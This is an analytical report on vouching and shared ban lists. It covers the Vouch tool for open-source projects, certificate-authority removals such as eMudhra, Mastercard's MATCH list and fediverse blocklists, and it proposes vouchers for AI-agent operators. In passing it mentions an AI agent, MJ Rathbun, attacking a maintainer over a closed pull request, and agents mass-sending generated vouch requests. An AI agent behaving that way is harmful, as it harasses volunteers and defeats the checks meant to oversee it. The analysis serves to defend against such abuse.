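In early 2026 a flood of machine-written code renewed open-source maintainers' interest in vouching. RedMonk, a firm that studies software developers, described how several projects reacted that January. The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer tool, ended a bug bounty that had paid out $86,000 over six years. About a fifth of the reports it received in 2025 were AI-generated junk, and only 5 per cent described real vulnerabilities. The maintainers of tldraw, a drawing program, began automatically closing every outside pull request. Since August, the Ghostty project, a terminal program founded by Mitchell Hashimoto, had required contributors to disclose any use of AI, and it now threatened to ban people for bad AI-generated code.

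Hashimoto published Vouch the next month, crediting an existing system in a project called Pi. In his view, writing a plausible change used to take enough work to put off most unqualified people, and AI has removed that barrier. As mitchellh, in *Vouch*, he documents a tool that keeps its list in one plain text file, VOUCHED.td, inside the project's own repository. A short one might look like this:

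```
# People who may open pull requests
github:annika
-github:fastfixes sent the same broken patch five times
github:tomasz
```

Each line holds one account name, with an optional prefix for the hosting site and an optional reason after the name. A minus sign means that the project has denounced the account. When somebody opens a pull request, a script checks whether they are vouched, denounced or unknown. Projects can have the script close requests from denounced accounts only, or from unknown ones too. Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), an index entry that reproduces a later version of the documentation, adds that the tool can also check people who file bug reports. By default, anyone with at least permission to sort the project's incoming issues can vouch or denounce by writing a comment.

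Ghostty asks first-time contributors to open a discussion that briefly describes what they want to change and why. It tells them to "write in your own voice". If a maintainer replies "!vouch", they can submit code. People who contributed before the system began must ask as well. Anyone who repeatedly breaks the rules or sends poor work goes on the public list as denounced, and bots close whatever they post from then on.

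This is safer than PGP and Advogato because being vouched for doesn't give anybody the power to vouch. A maintainer who makes a mistake admits one bad account, and that account can't bring in others. Maintainers judge only whether an account seems likely to send sensible work, which is more useful to certify than a name. But because they don't ask who the newcomer is, they would be no better able than Shambaugh was to tell a court who had been operating an agent.

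The script automatically lets through the project's own collaborators and any account that GitHub marks as a bot. GitHub uses that mark for registered apps, such as those that update a project's dependencies, and not for ordinary accounts run by AI agents, so the script treats such an agent as an unknown person. Under the strict form of Vouch, the AI agent MJ Rathbun might have had no particular maintainer to blame for its closed pull request, but it could still have asked for a vouch and attacked whoever refused.

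Interest in the tool is easier to measure than its use. Eleven days after Hashimoto created the repository, 3,024 people had starred it on GitHub (roughly, bookmarked it) and 45 had copied the code. *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs* shows that members of other projects, including the web publishing system Plone, discussed adopting it. But at that point the documentation still described it as an experimental system in use by Ghostty.

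### Lists that travel between projects

Ghostty's maintainers publish their denunciations partly so that projects that trust them can block the same people automatically. Vouch can read other projects' lists. Hashimoto wrote in his announcement that he hoped vouching for or denouncing somebody in one project would have "ripple effects" in others, which would be a small version of network-wide exclusion.

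The first attempt to pool the lists was vouchbook.dev, made by rosslazer. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, rosslazer describes a program that finds every VOUCHED.td file on GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from projects with many stars. The next step was to let projects approve contributors automatically based on the score.

A commenter objected that people could create projects just to vouch for themselves, and could farm stars to make those projects look important. The commenter also said the scores would encourage people to contribute to big projects and neglect small ones, and suggested something like PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from pages that other important pages link to. The maker liked the idea but had chosen the simplest method because so few projects were using Vouch.

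PageRank alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Ruderman and Levien both show that it resists attack only if the calculation starts from pages the attacker can't create at will. If every page counts equally at the start, an attacker can gain rank by creating more pages. So vouchbook would have needed a starting set, perhaps a few dozen well-known projects picked by hand, and contributors to those projects would have had an advantage over everyone else.

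Tangled, a code-hosting service built on the same protocol as the social network Bluesky, leaves the judgement with each user. One of its developers reports in *2026-18* (2026) that vouching has launched there and that he already finds it very useful for picking out trustworthy pull requests to Tangled's own code. He adds in *2026-19* (2026) that when a user receives a pull request, the site now suggests vouching for the sender or denouncing them, and attaches the request to the vouch as evidence. People in the user's circle can then read the code and judge for themselves. He has an interest in the feature, but attaching evidence seems a real improvement over listing a bare name with a minus sign.

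How much shared denunciations could achieve depends partly on how often maintainers flag bad contributions. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as AI slop, meaning low-value generated code. They found 1,786 in 76 projects up to the end of July 2026. The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed at about that level. These figures are a minimum, because many maintainers close such requests without labelling them.

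The 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account had sent one. If every project had used a shared list to refuse accounts as soon as one maintainer flagged them, this would have stopped at most 712 requests (1,786 − 1,074), or 40 per cent. The gain from sharing bans would have been smaller, since some repeat offenders kept writing to the same project, which could have banned them by itself. Requiring a vouch for unknown accounts could have stopped first offences too, but it would also have stopped many honest first contributions. Vouching would therefore stop considerably more of these requests than shared bans, though bans might matter more against the few persistent offenders, one of whom sent 52 flagged requests.

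### Projects that disagree about what counts as an offence

A denunciation is most useful to a project that has the same rules as the one that issued it, and projects' rules about AI differ widely. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 projects and communities with explicit rules on AI contributions:

| Approach | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them under conditions such as disclosure and human responsibility | 40 | llama.cpp, software for running language models |
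| Refuse them | 14 | QEMU, a program that simulates computers |
| Apply the usual standards, whoever or whatever wrote the code | 13 | curl |

The QEMU project declines contributions it believes include AI-generated content, because the copyright status of such code is uncertain. Someone QEMU denounced for this might be an excellent contributor to llama.cpp, which accepts AI assistance if the contributor discloses it. Vouch's file can include a reason, but its check reports only whether an account is vouched, denounced or unknown, so a script that imported a QEMU denunciation would apply QEMU's rule to a project that had rejected it.

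Hora and Robbes found AI policies in only 118 of 1,000 leading GitHub projects, and many of these policies were vague (cited in Robles and German, 2026, *You can contribute if you*).

Vouches should be more useful to other communities than denunciations. If Ghostty's maintainers think a contributor understands the code they submit and answers questions about it, other maintainers will probably find the same. Even projects that accept AI-written code often require contributors to do both. CloudNativePG, a database project in Yang and colleagues' sample, holds the human contributor solely responsible and doesn't accept "The AI generated it" as an answer.

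### Newcomers, wrong denunciations and sold accounts

The most common worry about vouching is that it shuts out people who don't know anyone. Ghostty's version mostly avoids this, because a newcomer can get a vouch from a maintainer they have never met by writing a short note. That is a small burden, especially compared with tldraw's policy of closing every outside pull request. It has also become harder for projects to let newcomers start with easy issues, which was the older way in. RedMonk quotes Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, as saying that an issue marked "good first issue" now attracts a flood of generated code within 24 hours.

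However, a request for a vouch works only while it takes some human effort. Current language models can write a short note that sounds plausibly personal, and an operator could have an agent send one to every project that uses Vouch. Maintainers would then be reading generated requests instead of generated code. The requests are quicker to read, so this is still an improvement, but it doesn't restore the barrier that Hashimoto wants back.

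Communities can also set the barrier too high. Blinkenshell, a small community that gives its members accounts on a shared computer, cut its requirement from three vouches to two because newcomers found it too hard to get in. Negative vouches had counted double, but the administrators gave them the same weight as positive ones after finding that they discouraged people and were hard to overcome. The administrators also required members to log in and write a reason, so that members would think before vouching.

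Vouch's denunciations are harsher than that. The list is public, and although a maintainer can delete a line in seconds, the repository's history keeps the name and any insult after it. Ghostty's rules on denunciation mention no appeal and no expiry date, whereas a FidoNet sysop whom a coordinator had removed could appeal through several levels. The evidence can also be thin. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers gave no reason for flagging 439 of the pull requests, and for another 117 they said only that the code looked AI-generated. Those maintainers were only closing a request, and a hunch may be enough for that, but it is a poor reason for many other projects to refuse somebody.

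Hashimoto answers that projects must decide for themselves whom to vouch for, whom to denounce and what the consequences are, and says he is "not the value police for the world". He told RedMonk's readers that Ghostty's policy was "an anti-idiot stance", not a stance against AI, which Ghostty's own maintainers use daily. Volunteers can reasonably decide whose code to read in their spare time. But his argument weakens once projects automatically import each other's lists, as it did for blocklist publishers who said they only supplied information.

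Accounts can also change hands. In a comment on *Proposing Botwatch*, abnercoimbre's proposal for another vouching system, icefox objected that people farm accounts and sell them to spammers, so a vouch would at least need a date. A vouch in VOUCHED.td is attached to an account name, has no required date and never lapses, so anyone who buys a vouched account gets the vouch too. An agent also gets the vouch if a contributor who earned it by hand later lets the agent use the account unsupervised. Expiry dates would limit both problems, but maintainers would have to vouch for everyone again whenever the vouches expired.

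Icefox thought an invitation tree would be easier to use than a web of trust. Lobsters, the link-sharing site where the exchange took place, admits people only if a member invites them, and the record of who invited whom is public. If several bad accounts appear, the moderators can look up who invited them. A seller of farmed accounts would have to keep finding different members to invite them, or damage a member's reputation with each batch.

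Ghostty's maintainers have a reason to be careful about whom they vouch for, because they have to read whatever the newcomer sends. A project that imports their list benefits from that care, but if they grow careless, Vouch gives it no way to penalize them other than to stop importing the list.

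## Who disciplines the organisations that vouch?

If a project stops importing a careless maintainer's list, the maintainer loses almost nothing. Browser makers can impose much heavier penalties on careless organisations that vouch for websites. Every secure website relies on a certificate authority, which confirms who controls the site's name and signs a certificate saying so. The makers of Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge decide which authorities' signatures their browsers accept, and since 2011 they have pushed several authorities out of the business.

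### From a browser's list to a website

Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep a list of authorities' public keys, known as roots. Roughly a hundred organisations are on all the major lists, according to MK's *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm*. A company can also add its own roots to its staff's computers.

An authority uses its root key as little as possible. The root key signs certificates for intermediate keys, and the intermediate keys sign the certificates of websites. When somebody visits bank.example, the browser goes through these steps:

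1. The site sends its certificate, which ties the name bank.example to a public key, along with the intermediate's certificate.
2. The browser checks the signature on the site's certificate with the intermediate's key, and the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the root key.
3. It checks that the root is on its list, that the name matches and that the certificates have not expired.
4. The site signs fresh data with its private key, which proves that it holds the key in the certificate.

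For the most common kind of certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. It issues a random code, which the applicant puts on the site or in its DNS records. Software can do this in seconds, and Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, charges nothing. For more expensive certificates, the authority also checks that a company exists and that the applicant acts for it.

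Browser makers decide for all their users which certificate authorities to trust, whereas PGP users chose for themselves whose signatures to rely on. For years, any authority on a browser's list could also vouch for any site. An authority in one country could sign a certificate for a foreign bank without the bank's knowledge, and browsers would accept it. Every site's security therefore depended on the least careful authority on the list.

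In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and kept it secret. The public found out in late August, after a user in Iran saw a warning from Chrome, which had Google's genuine keys built in. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt in September.

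### Rules, audits and public files

Authorities and browser makers agree on minimum rules, the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover how to check applicants, how to protect keys and how quickly to revoke a faulty certificate. Auditors examine each authority every year. An authority that breaks a rule must explain the breach on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can ask questions.

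The case of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, tested all of these in October 2026. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) records that a researcher named Wayne reported having the private keys of eight of its intermediates, and proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here" with each one. Each key should have been a random 384-bit number. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) found that one was 4, another was 56 and a third was 115, and recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second.

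The keys had been that weak for 18 months, and two independent audits had missed the problem, according to Greig (2026) in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. The certificates looked normal, so the only way to find the fault was to try guessing the keys, which apparently no auditor did.

Public questioning on Bugzilla then helped to expose a second fault. Authorities are supposed to keep private keys inside hardware that does not release them. The keys of eight more eMudhra intermediates had passed through the memory of an ordinary program, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). These keys were strong, and eMudhra had no evidence that anyone had copied them, but it could not show that it had followed its own rules. It revoked the eight intermediates on 7 November.

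### How a transparency log works

Audits and questions depend partly on what an authority discloses. After DigiNotar, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of certificates, so that outsiders could see what authorities were signing. Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* that Google, however careful it is, cannot stop an authority from signing a false certificate for google.com, but it can watch the logs and have the certificate revoked.

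The authority first sends a draft of the certificate to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day. The authority puts the receipts in the finished certificate, and the major browsers reject a certificate without enough of them. An attacker who wants a false certificate to work in those browsers therefore has to publish it.

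A log's operator might try to delete an embarrassing entry later. To make this detectable, the log uses a hash function *H*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. With four certificates, the log's software computes

*a* = *H*(*H*(*c*₁), *H*(*c*₂))

*b* = *H*(*H*(*c*₃), *H*(*c*₄))

*top* = *H*(*a*, *b*)

and the operator signs *top*. Changing any certificate changes *top*. To prove that *c*₃ is in the log, the operator supplies only *H*(*c*₄) and *a*, and anyone can recompute *top* from those and *c*₃. For a log of a billion certificates, the proof needs only about 30 fingerprints. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so the people who monitor logs need to compare the signed values they receive.

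Helme stresses that a log detects a wrong certificate but does not prevent it. A false certificate can work until somebody notices, and nobody may be checking the logs. Much software, including programming tools such as curl, Python and git, never checks for receipts. The logs contained no website certificates signed with eMudhra's eight weak keys, so people using up-to-date browsers were safe. Whether anyone attacked other software is unknown. Apple blocked the weak keys for the Mac's built-in command-line tools on 9 November, more than three weeks after Wayne's report.

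A log of vouches for agent operators would probably catch fewer errors than a log of website certificates. Google looks for false google.com certificates because they impersonate Google. A vouch for an invented operator impersonates nobody, so there is no victim to look for it. Platforms would have to look for patterns, such as a voucher that signed for 5,000 strangers in a week.

### Removing an authority

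Browser makers have removed authorities for very different faults and with very different amounts of notice:

| Authority | Cause | Notice | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (Netherlands), 2011 | An intruder issued false certificates and the company hid it | Days | Stopped working, including those of Dutch government sites |
| Symantec (US), 2017 to 2018 | Years of improperly issued certificates | About 18 months, from first proposal to last stage | Stopped working in two stages |
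| Entrust (US), 2024 | Repeated rule-breaking and unkept promises | Over four months | Worked until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary), 2025 | Repeated rule-breaking and unkept promises | Two months | Worked until they expired |
| Firmaprofesional (Spain), 2026 | Its root did not meet a rule that such roots serve only websites | Under 12 weeks | Worked until they expired |
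| eMudhra (India), first root, October 2026 | Keys anyone could guess | None | Owners had to replace them |
| eMudhra, second root, November 2026 | No proof that it had handled other keys safely | Under two weeks | Spared by Chrome but not by Edge |

Since the Entrust case, Google has usually refused only an authority's new certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) said that Chrome would accept any Chunghwa Telecom or Netlock certificate logged by 31 July 2025 until it expired, so site owners could switch authorities at their next renewal. The cut-off uses the date on the log's receipt because an authority can lie about the date it writes in a certificate. WoSign, a Chinese authority, did this in 2016 to get round a deadline.

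This largely answers the objection that punishing a voucher hurts clients who did nothing wrong. It doesn't work when someone else may hold the voucher's key, because then no signature from that key is reliable. Google and Mozilla therefore blocked eMudhra's weak intermediates within hours. Removing eMudhra's root would not have been enough, because another authority, Sectigo, had also signed certificates for the same keys.

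Owners of certificates under that root had to replace them quickly. Customers in the United States who held about 30,800 of these certificates switched to eMudhra's second root. In early November the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would refuse certificates from the second root logged after 16 November. Microsoft scheduled the removal of that root from Edge for the same day, which would affect older certificates too. InCommon, which supplies American universities and was probably the customer that had just switched, told them to replace their certificates by the end of that day. Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) lists reports that two Indian government sites would not load. However, IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026) says that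 government sources quoted by NDTV Profit described the effect on Indian sites as limited and temporary.

Large certificate authorities are harder to remove than small ones. Google requires an authority to bring Chrome's users more benefit than risk. By that standard, it can easily drop an authority that few sites use, but it would tolerate more misconduct from one that a third of sites use. Symantec had issued about 30 per cent of the web's valid certificates in 2015. In March 2017, Google's engineers proposed phasing out trust in its certificates, after concluding that Symantec and its partners had improperly issued at least 30,000 of them. Symantec called the claims exaggerated. An immediate ban would have put warnings on a large part of the web, and many users would have blamed Chrome. The phase-out ended in October 2018, by which time Symantec had sold the business to its competitor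 DigiCert.

The strength of the threat of removal also depends on how much the business is worth to the authority. Website certificates brought in about 1 per cent of eMudhra's revenue, and the company left the market within a week of Wayne's report. Dickson (2024) wrote in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* that Google's decision was firm but that Entrust might regain trust by showing real change. Entrust instead left the market too, selling its certificate business to Sectigo.

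### Why short lifetimes are replacing revocation

When an authority revokes a certificate, browsers need a way to detect it. At first each authority published a list of revoked certificates, but the lists grew long and slow to download. A later system let browsers check one certificate at a time with the authority. This delayed page loading and revealed to the authority which sites people were visiting.

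If the authority didn't answer a browser's check, most browsers showed the page anyway, because otherwise one broken server could have taken thousands of sites offline. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security, compared these checks to a seat belt that snaps when you crash, because an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the check too.

Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to browsers in compact lists, which is how Google blocked eMudhra's keys so quickly. Most other software gets no such list. eMudhra's chairman said the company had revoked the weak intermediates within 14 hours, but Greig quotes a warning from Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype that outdated software may keep accepting them. The intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040.

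An expiry date, by contrast, works even if the software never contacts anybody. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted a proposal from Apple that sharply cuts how long a website's certificate may last, as Heaton (2026), in *The HTTPS padlock is about to need renewing eight times a year*, describes:

| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
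| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

If someone steals a site's key at a random moment and nobody checks for revocation, the thief can use it for half the certificate's life on average. That was 199 days under the old limit and will be about 24 days starting in 2029. Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Its default will fall from 90 to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days in 2028, and site owners can already choose six-day certificates, according to Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

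Frequent renewal takes little effort when software does it. Heaton expects trouble with phone systems, factory machines and other equipment whose certificates people renew by hand. The new limits also apply only to websites' certificates, so they would not have shortened the 15-year life of eMudhra's intermediate certificates.

Short lifetimes would suit vouches for agent operators. If a vouch lasted a week and the voucher refused to renew it, the operator would be excluded within a week, even from a small site that never looked up revocations. The voucher would learn from renewal requests that the operator was still active, but not which sites its agents visited.

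### What a certificate leaves out

Many people once took a browser's padlock to mean that a site was honest, but the fraudster whose bank-alerts.example passed all three email checks could also get a valid certificate for that name. By the end of 2020, more than four in five of the phishing sites that the security company PhishLabs examined had a certificate. Let's Encrypt argued in 2015 that certificate authorities were badly placed to police what sites contain. That seems right, since the check takes seconds and a site can change completely the next day.

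Extended validation was an attempt to sell a stronger certificate. The authority checked that the company legally existed, and browsers showed the company's name beside the address. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a company named Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got an extended-validation certificate for it, so his site could show the same name as the well-known payments company. Google's researchers later found that people behaved much the same when Chrome left the name out. Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar in 2019.

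Browser makers discipline certificate authorities for inaccurate certificates and careless handling of keys, not for their customers' conduct. The evidence is unusually good because a false certificate is itself proof of the error. An operator's misbehaviour is much weaker evidence against the organisation that vouched for it, which may have checked carefully and been unlucky.

Platforms could compare vouchers by how many of their clients are listed, but only if the vouchers are large. In the earlier example, 0.5 per cent of clients would misbehave after careful checks and 2 per cent after none, and platforms caught 30 per cent of offenders. A careful voucher with 20 clients would then have a 3 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them listed, and a careless one an 11 per cent chance, so platforms could learn little from either record. With 2,000 clients, the careful voucher would expect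 3 listings and the careless one 12, a clear difference, but vouchers that large are also the hardest to remove.

### Who judges the browser makers?

A few companies make these decisions, much as a few companies set the terms for email. Google has the most power, and its rules go well beyond punishing misconduct. *Google Chrome Root Removal* (DigiCert, 2026) explains that Chrome dropped three DigiCert roots in July 2026 because they did not serve websites exclusively. DigiCert also says that from September 2027 Chrome will accept at most two active website roots from each authority. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome will stop accepting one common type of authority key on 15 March 2027, and that affected sites will show a full-page warning until they install new certificates. Their operators have just over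 three months to do this before the change.

Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors. An authority that Chrome drops can argue its case in public but has no independent body to appeal to. All four browser makers are American, and several of the authorities they have removed were national suppliers in other countries. In 2024 the European Union limited browser makers' discretion with a law that requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities approved by its member governments. Hundreds of security researchers had objected that a browser maker might then be unable to drop a dangerous authority. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures when there are substantiated security concerns.

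The best defence of the browser makers is that nobody else enforced the rules. DigiNotar and eMudhra had both passed audits, but certificate authorities choose and pay their auditors. Customers have little reason to prefer a careful authority, because a careless one's certificates work just as well until browsers remove it from their lists. The harm falls on people who visit the sites, and browser makers want to keep those people as users. The Unmitigated Risk blog post *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) described the removal of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock as another case of authorities failing to learn a basic lesson.

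On the removals, this defence seems to me stronger than the criticism. The faults are on public record, and none of the removals looks like a move against a rival. Browser makers also decide separately, as they did over eMudhra's second root, and a company that disagrees with Google can restore a removed authority on its own machines. But the lack of an appeal is a weakness, and it would matter more for agent operators, because it is far easier to misjudge somebody's conduct than to misjudge whether a private key is the number 4.

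### What agent platforms could copy

A scheme in which vouchers answer for agent operators could take over these parts:

- Each large platform publishes the list of vouchers it accepts, with the conditions for joining and leaving it. Other platforms may use the list but can depart from it.
- A voucher that makes a serious mistake explains it in a public file, and platforms check later whether it kept its promises.
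- Vouchers record every vouch in a public log. The log should hold a pseudonymous identifier, because a public list of websites does little harm but a public list of people and their agents could do a lot.
- Vouches last days or weeks, and software renews them.
- A platform that loses confidence in a voucher refuses its new vouches and lets the old ones run out, using the log's dates. It blocks everything at once only if somebody else may have the voucher's key.

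Platforms would also need two new rules. Browser makers never limited how much of the web one certificate authority could serve, and Symantec's size delayed its removal by more than a year, so platforms should cap each voucher's share of operators while the vouchers are still small. Before they remove anyone, platforms should also agree on an outside body to hear appeals.

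## What happens when organisations share ban lists?

Browser makers often drop the same certificate authority, but each decides for itself. Companies that process card payments report the merchants they drop to a common database, and have to search it before they sign up a new merchant. Administrators of small social networks import one another's blocklists, and large technology companies pass on leads about people who abuse children. A shared ban on agent operators would probably be based on one of these schemes, and would have the same weaknesses.

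### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

A shop that wants to accept Mastercard needs a contract with an acquirer, a bank or payment company that connects it to the card network. The acquirer is responsible to Mastercard for the shop. If thieves steal card numbers from the shop, Mastercard can charge the acquirer up to $100,000 for each security requirement the shop had broken, under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025). When a theft affects 50,000 cards or more, the acquirer may also have to help pay for other banks' replacement cards.

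An acquirer that parts with a merchant over certain kinds of trouble must report it to MATCH, short for Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants. Card payments therefore already combine all four parts of the proposal for agent operators, with the acquirer as the voucher. The list works like this:

1. Before signing a merchant, the acquirer searches MATCH for the business and its owners.
2. If either side later ends the contract and the acquirer has reason to believe that one of Mastercard's listing reasons applies, the acquirer must add the merchant within five calendar days.
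3. Any acquirer that searched for the same merchant in the previous year can see an alert.
4. The record stays for five years, after which the system deletes it.

A search compares names, addresses, phone numbers, tax numbers, email addresses and websites, including the personal details of up to five owners. One match, such as an owner's phone number, is enough to bring up a record. The search also matches names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ". A banned merchant who registers a new company in their own name will therefore probably turn up in the next search. To start again, they would need to use somebody else's name, which is much harder than opening a new GitHub account.

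Some fraudsters use another person's name, and Mastercard has a listing reason for this. The entry then contains the victim's details, and the victim may know nothing about it. Mastercard tells acquirers to take extra care with these entries, because the next applicant under that name may be the victim.

There are eleven reasons for listing a merchant. Some describe serious wrongdoing, such as illegal transactions or threatening a cardholder. Others cover insolvency, a theft of card data that led to fraud, and breaches of Mastercard's rules on matters like minimum purchases. Two reasons, excessive chargebacks and fraud, have numerical thresholds. Chargebacks are payments that banks reverse after a dispute. An acquirer must list a merchant if its chargebacks exceed 1.5 per cent of its Mastercard transactions and come to at least $5,000 over three months. The main threshold for fraud is 8 per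 cent of sales by value.

Mastercard's rules allow an acquirer to take on a listed merchant, but few acquirers have much reason to. According to Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*, a listed merchant generally can't use Stripe, one of the largest payment companies. An acquirer is in the same position as the voucher who turned away a doubtful client in the earlier example.

New merchants also get extra scrutiny. Solidgate, a payment company, says that since July 2026 acquirers have had to investigate a merchant within 72 hours of certain warning signs, and that the strictest thresholds apply to merchants with less than six months of Mastercard history.

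### How a merchant gets off the list

Mastercard removes an entry early in two cases: the acquirer reports that it listed the merchant by mistake, or the merchant was listed for breaking the card industry's data-security standard and now complies. In the second case, the merchant can apply to Mastercard itself if the acquirer won't. Otherwise, the merchant has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to report a mistake, and the acquirer must reply within 30 days. A FidoNet sysop, by contrast, could appeal a removal to a second and a third official.

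A shop that had too many chargebacks must wait out the five years even if it has replaced the supplier who caused them and has had none since. Stripe's guidance confirms that Stripe cannot remove such a merchant from the list.

The Green Sheet (2025), a payments trade magazine, describes an acquirer that listed a merchant for fraud during a public controversy although there had been no fraud. The acquirer eventually withdrew the entry and acknowledged that it had dropped the merchant only because of the bad publicity. Another issue reports that acquirers hardly ever agree to remove an entry. It mentions a seller who stopped offering a weight-loss drug as soon as the US regulator banned it and was still listed twice. That story came from someone who advises merchants in trouble, so he would hear about failures more often than successes.

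Visa has a similar database, and a British case shows how a company can end up in it without anyone accusing it of fraud. In *DRN-5631811*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision, a company referred to as L opened an account with the acquirer Worldpay in November 2024 and tried a test transaction. Worldpay asked for more information, L thought the request excessive and refused, and the account closed. L then discovered that Worldpay had reported it to Visa. L said that its next provider had dropped it because of the entry and that it could not find another.

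Worldpay removed the entry after L complained, but it never gave a reason beyond its standard procedure. The ombudsman found that Worldpay had no specific obligation to explain and settled on £500, which Worldpay had already offered. Mastercard's rules are better on this point because an acquirer must tell a listed merchant who added it and for what reason.

These rules also give acquirers a reason to list merchants. An acquirer that fails to report a bad merchant can face a penalty and may lose a claim brought by the next acquirer to sign that merchant. Mastercard can penalise an acquirer that leaves errors uncorrected, or that threatens to list a merchant in order to collect minor debts. But a wrong listing comes to light only if a merchant that has just lost its income can prove the error, whereas a missed listing is discovered when the next acquirer loses money.

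### Blocklists in the fediverse

The fediverse is a collection of independently run social media servers, many of them using Mastodon, whose users can follow and reply to people on other servers. An administrator can ban a user only from their own server. They can also "defederate" from a badly run server, so that nobody on their own server sees anything from it. Like Usenet's passive death penalty, this cuts off every user of the blocked server, whatever they have done.

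Small servers rarely have paid moderators, so administrators share the work. *Securing Federated Platforms* (Roth and Lai, 2024) describes how moderators post warnings under the tag "#fediblock", and how directories such as The Bad Space and FediSeer collect many servers' decisions. An administrator can block hundreds of servers at once by importing somebody's list. Some list-makers guard against a single bad judgement by choosing a set of reference servers and listing a server only if a minimum number of them block it.

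Many administrators successfully cooperated in this way to cut off an obvious target, the platform Gab, which was popular with extremists. Less famous cases are harder. Moderators told Roth and Lai that without first-hand confirmation they could not tell which accounts had behaved badly enough to block. One of the 32 people they interviewed warned that hostile groups could circulate lists of marginalised people they wanted to silence. Another suggested a form of vouching, in which a server could join a shared list of good servers by agreeing to a minimum standard of moderation.

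An administrator who imports a list usually cannot check each entry, and the administrators who later import theirs cannot either.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 operators run agents and 1,000 of them are abusive and active on every platform. Each platform moderates well: it puts 60 per cent of the abusive operators on its ban list and, by mistake, only 0.2 per cent of the innocent ones.

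One platform's list then contains 600 abusive operators and 198 innocent ones, so about a quarter of those listed are innocent. The share is this large because innocent operators outnumber abusive ones 99 to 1 overall.

Now suppose ten platforms each ban anyone whom any of them lists. The chance that all ten miss an abusive operator is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, so nearly all 1,000 are out. But an innocent operator has ten chances to be unlucky. The probability of at least one mistaken listing is

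1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 2 per cent

which is 1,962 people. Two out of three banned operators are now innocent, and each has lost access to ten platforms where a single platform's mistake would have cost them one.

Requiring two listings changes the result completely. If each platform lists an operator with probability *q*, the chance of at least two listings out of ten is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰ − 10*q*(1 − *q*)⁹

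This probability is 99.8 per cent for abusive operators (*q* = 0.6) and about 1 in 5,600 for innocent operators (*q* = 0.002).

| How ten platforms decide whom to ban | Abusive operators banned | Innocent operators banned | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses only its own list (figures per platform) | 600 | 198 | 25% |
| Any one listing is enough | 1,000 | 1,962 | 66% |
| Two independent listings | 998 | 18 | 2% |
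| Two listings, some of them copied | 998 | 212 | 18% |
| Two listings, with shared blind spots | 998 | 618 | 38% |

The 2 per cent figure depends on the platforms making their mistakes independently. If nine of the ten import the other one's list, everyone on it has ten listings, but a quarter of them are still innocent. If only one in ten operators with a single listing gets a second because another platform copies the first without checking, the number of innocent people under the ban rises from 18 to 212, as the fourth row of the table shows.

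Platforms that never copy one another can still make the same mistakes. The last row assumes that each platform still wrongly lists 198 people, but always from the same group of 990, whose agents look suspicious for some harmless reason, such as sharing an internet address with a spammer. Everyone in the group has a one in five chance of being listed on each platform, and well over half end up with at least two listings. Platforms that buy the same detection software, or train their moderators on the same examples, could easily have this problem.

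Requiring two listings also lets through abusers who attack one site and leave, because they never get a second listing. In the studies of hostile internet addresses, different lists had few entries in common, so requiring two would have let through many attackers that one list had caught.

A platform can count independent listings only if it knows where each one came from. The PopSolutions Cooperative's *SysAdmin Chain of Trust for Federated Moderation* (2026), a draft protocol for the fediverse, objects that an imported list carries no proof of who decided on a block, when or why. In the draft, the server that first decides on a block signs the decision and attaches evidence, and each server that passes the block on adds its own signed entry. An administrator who receives the same block from ten servers can then see whether all ten go back to one decision.

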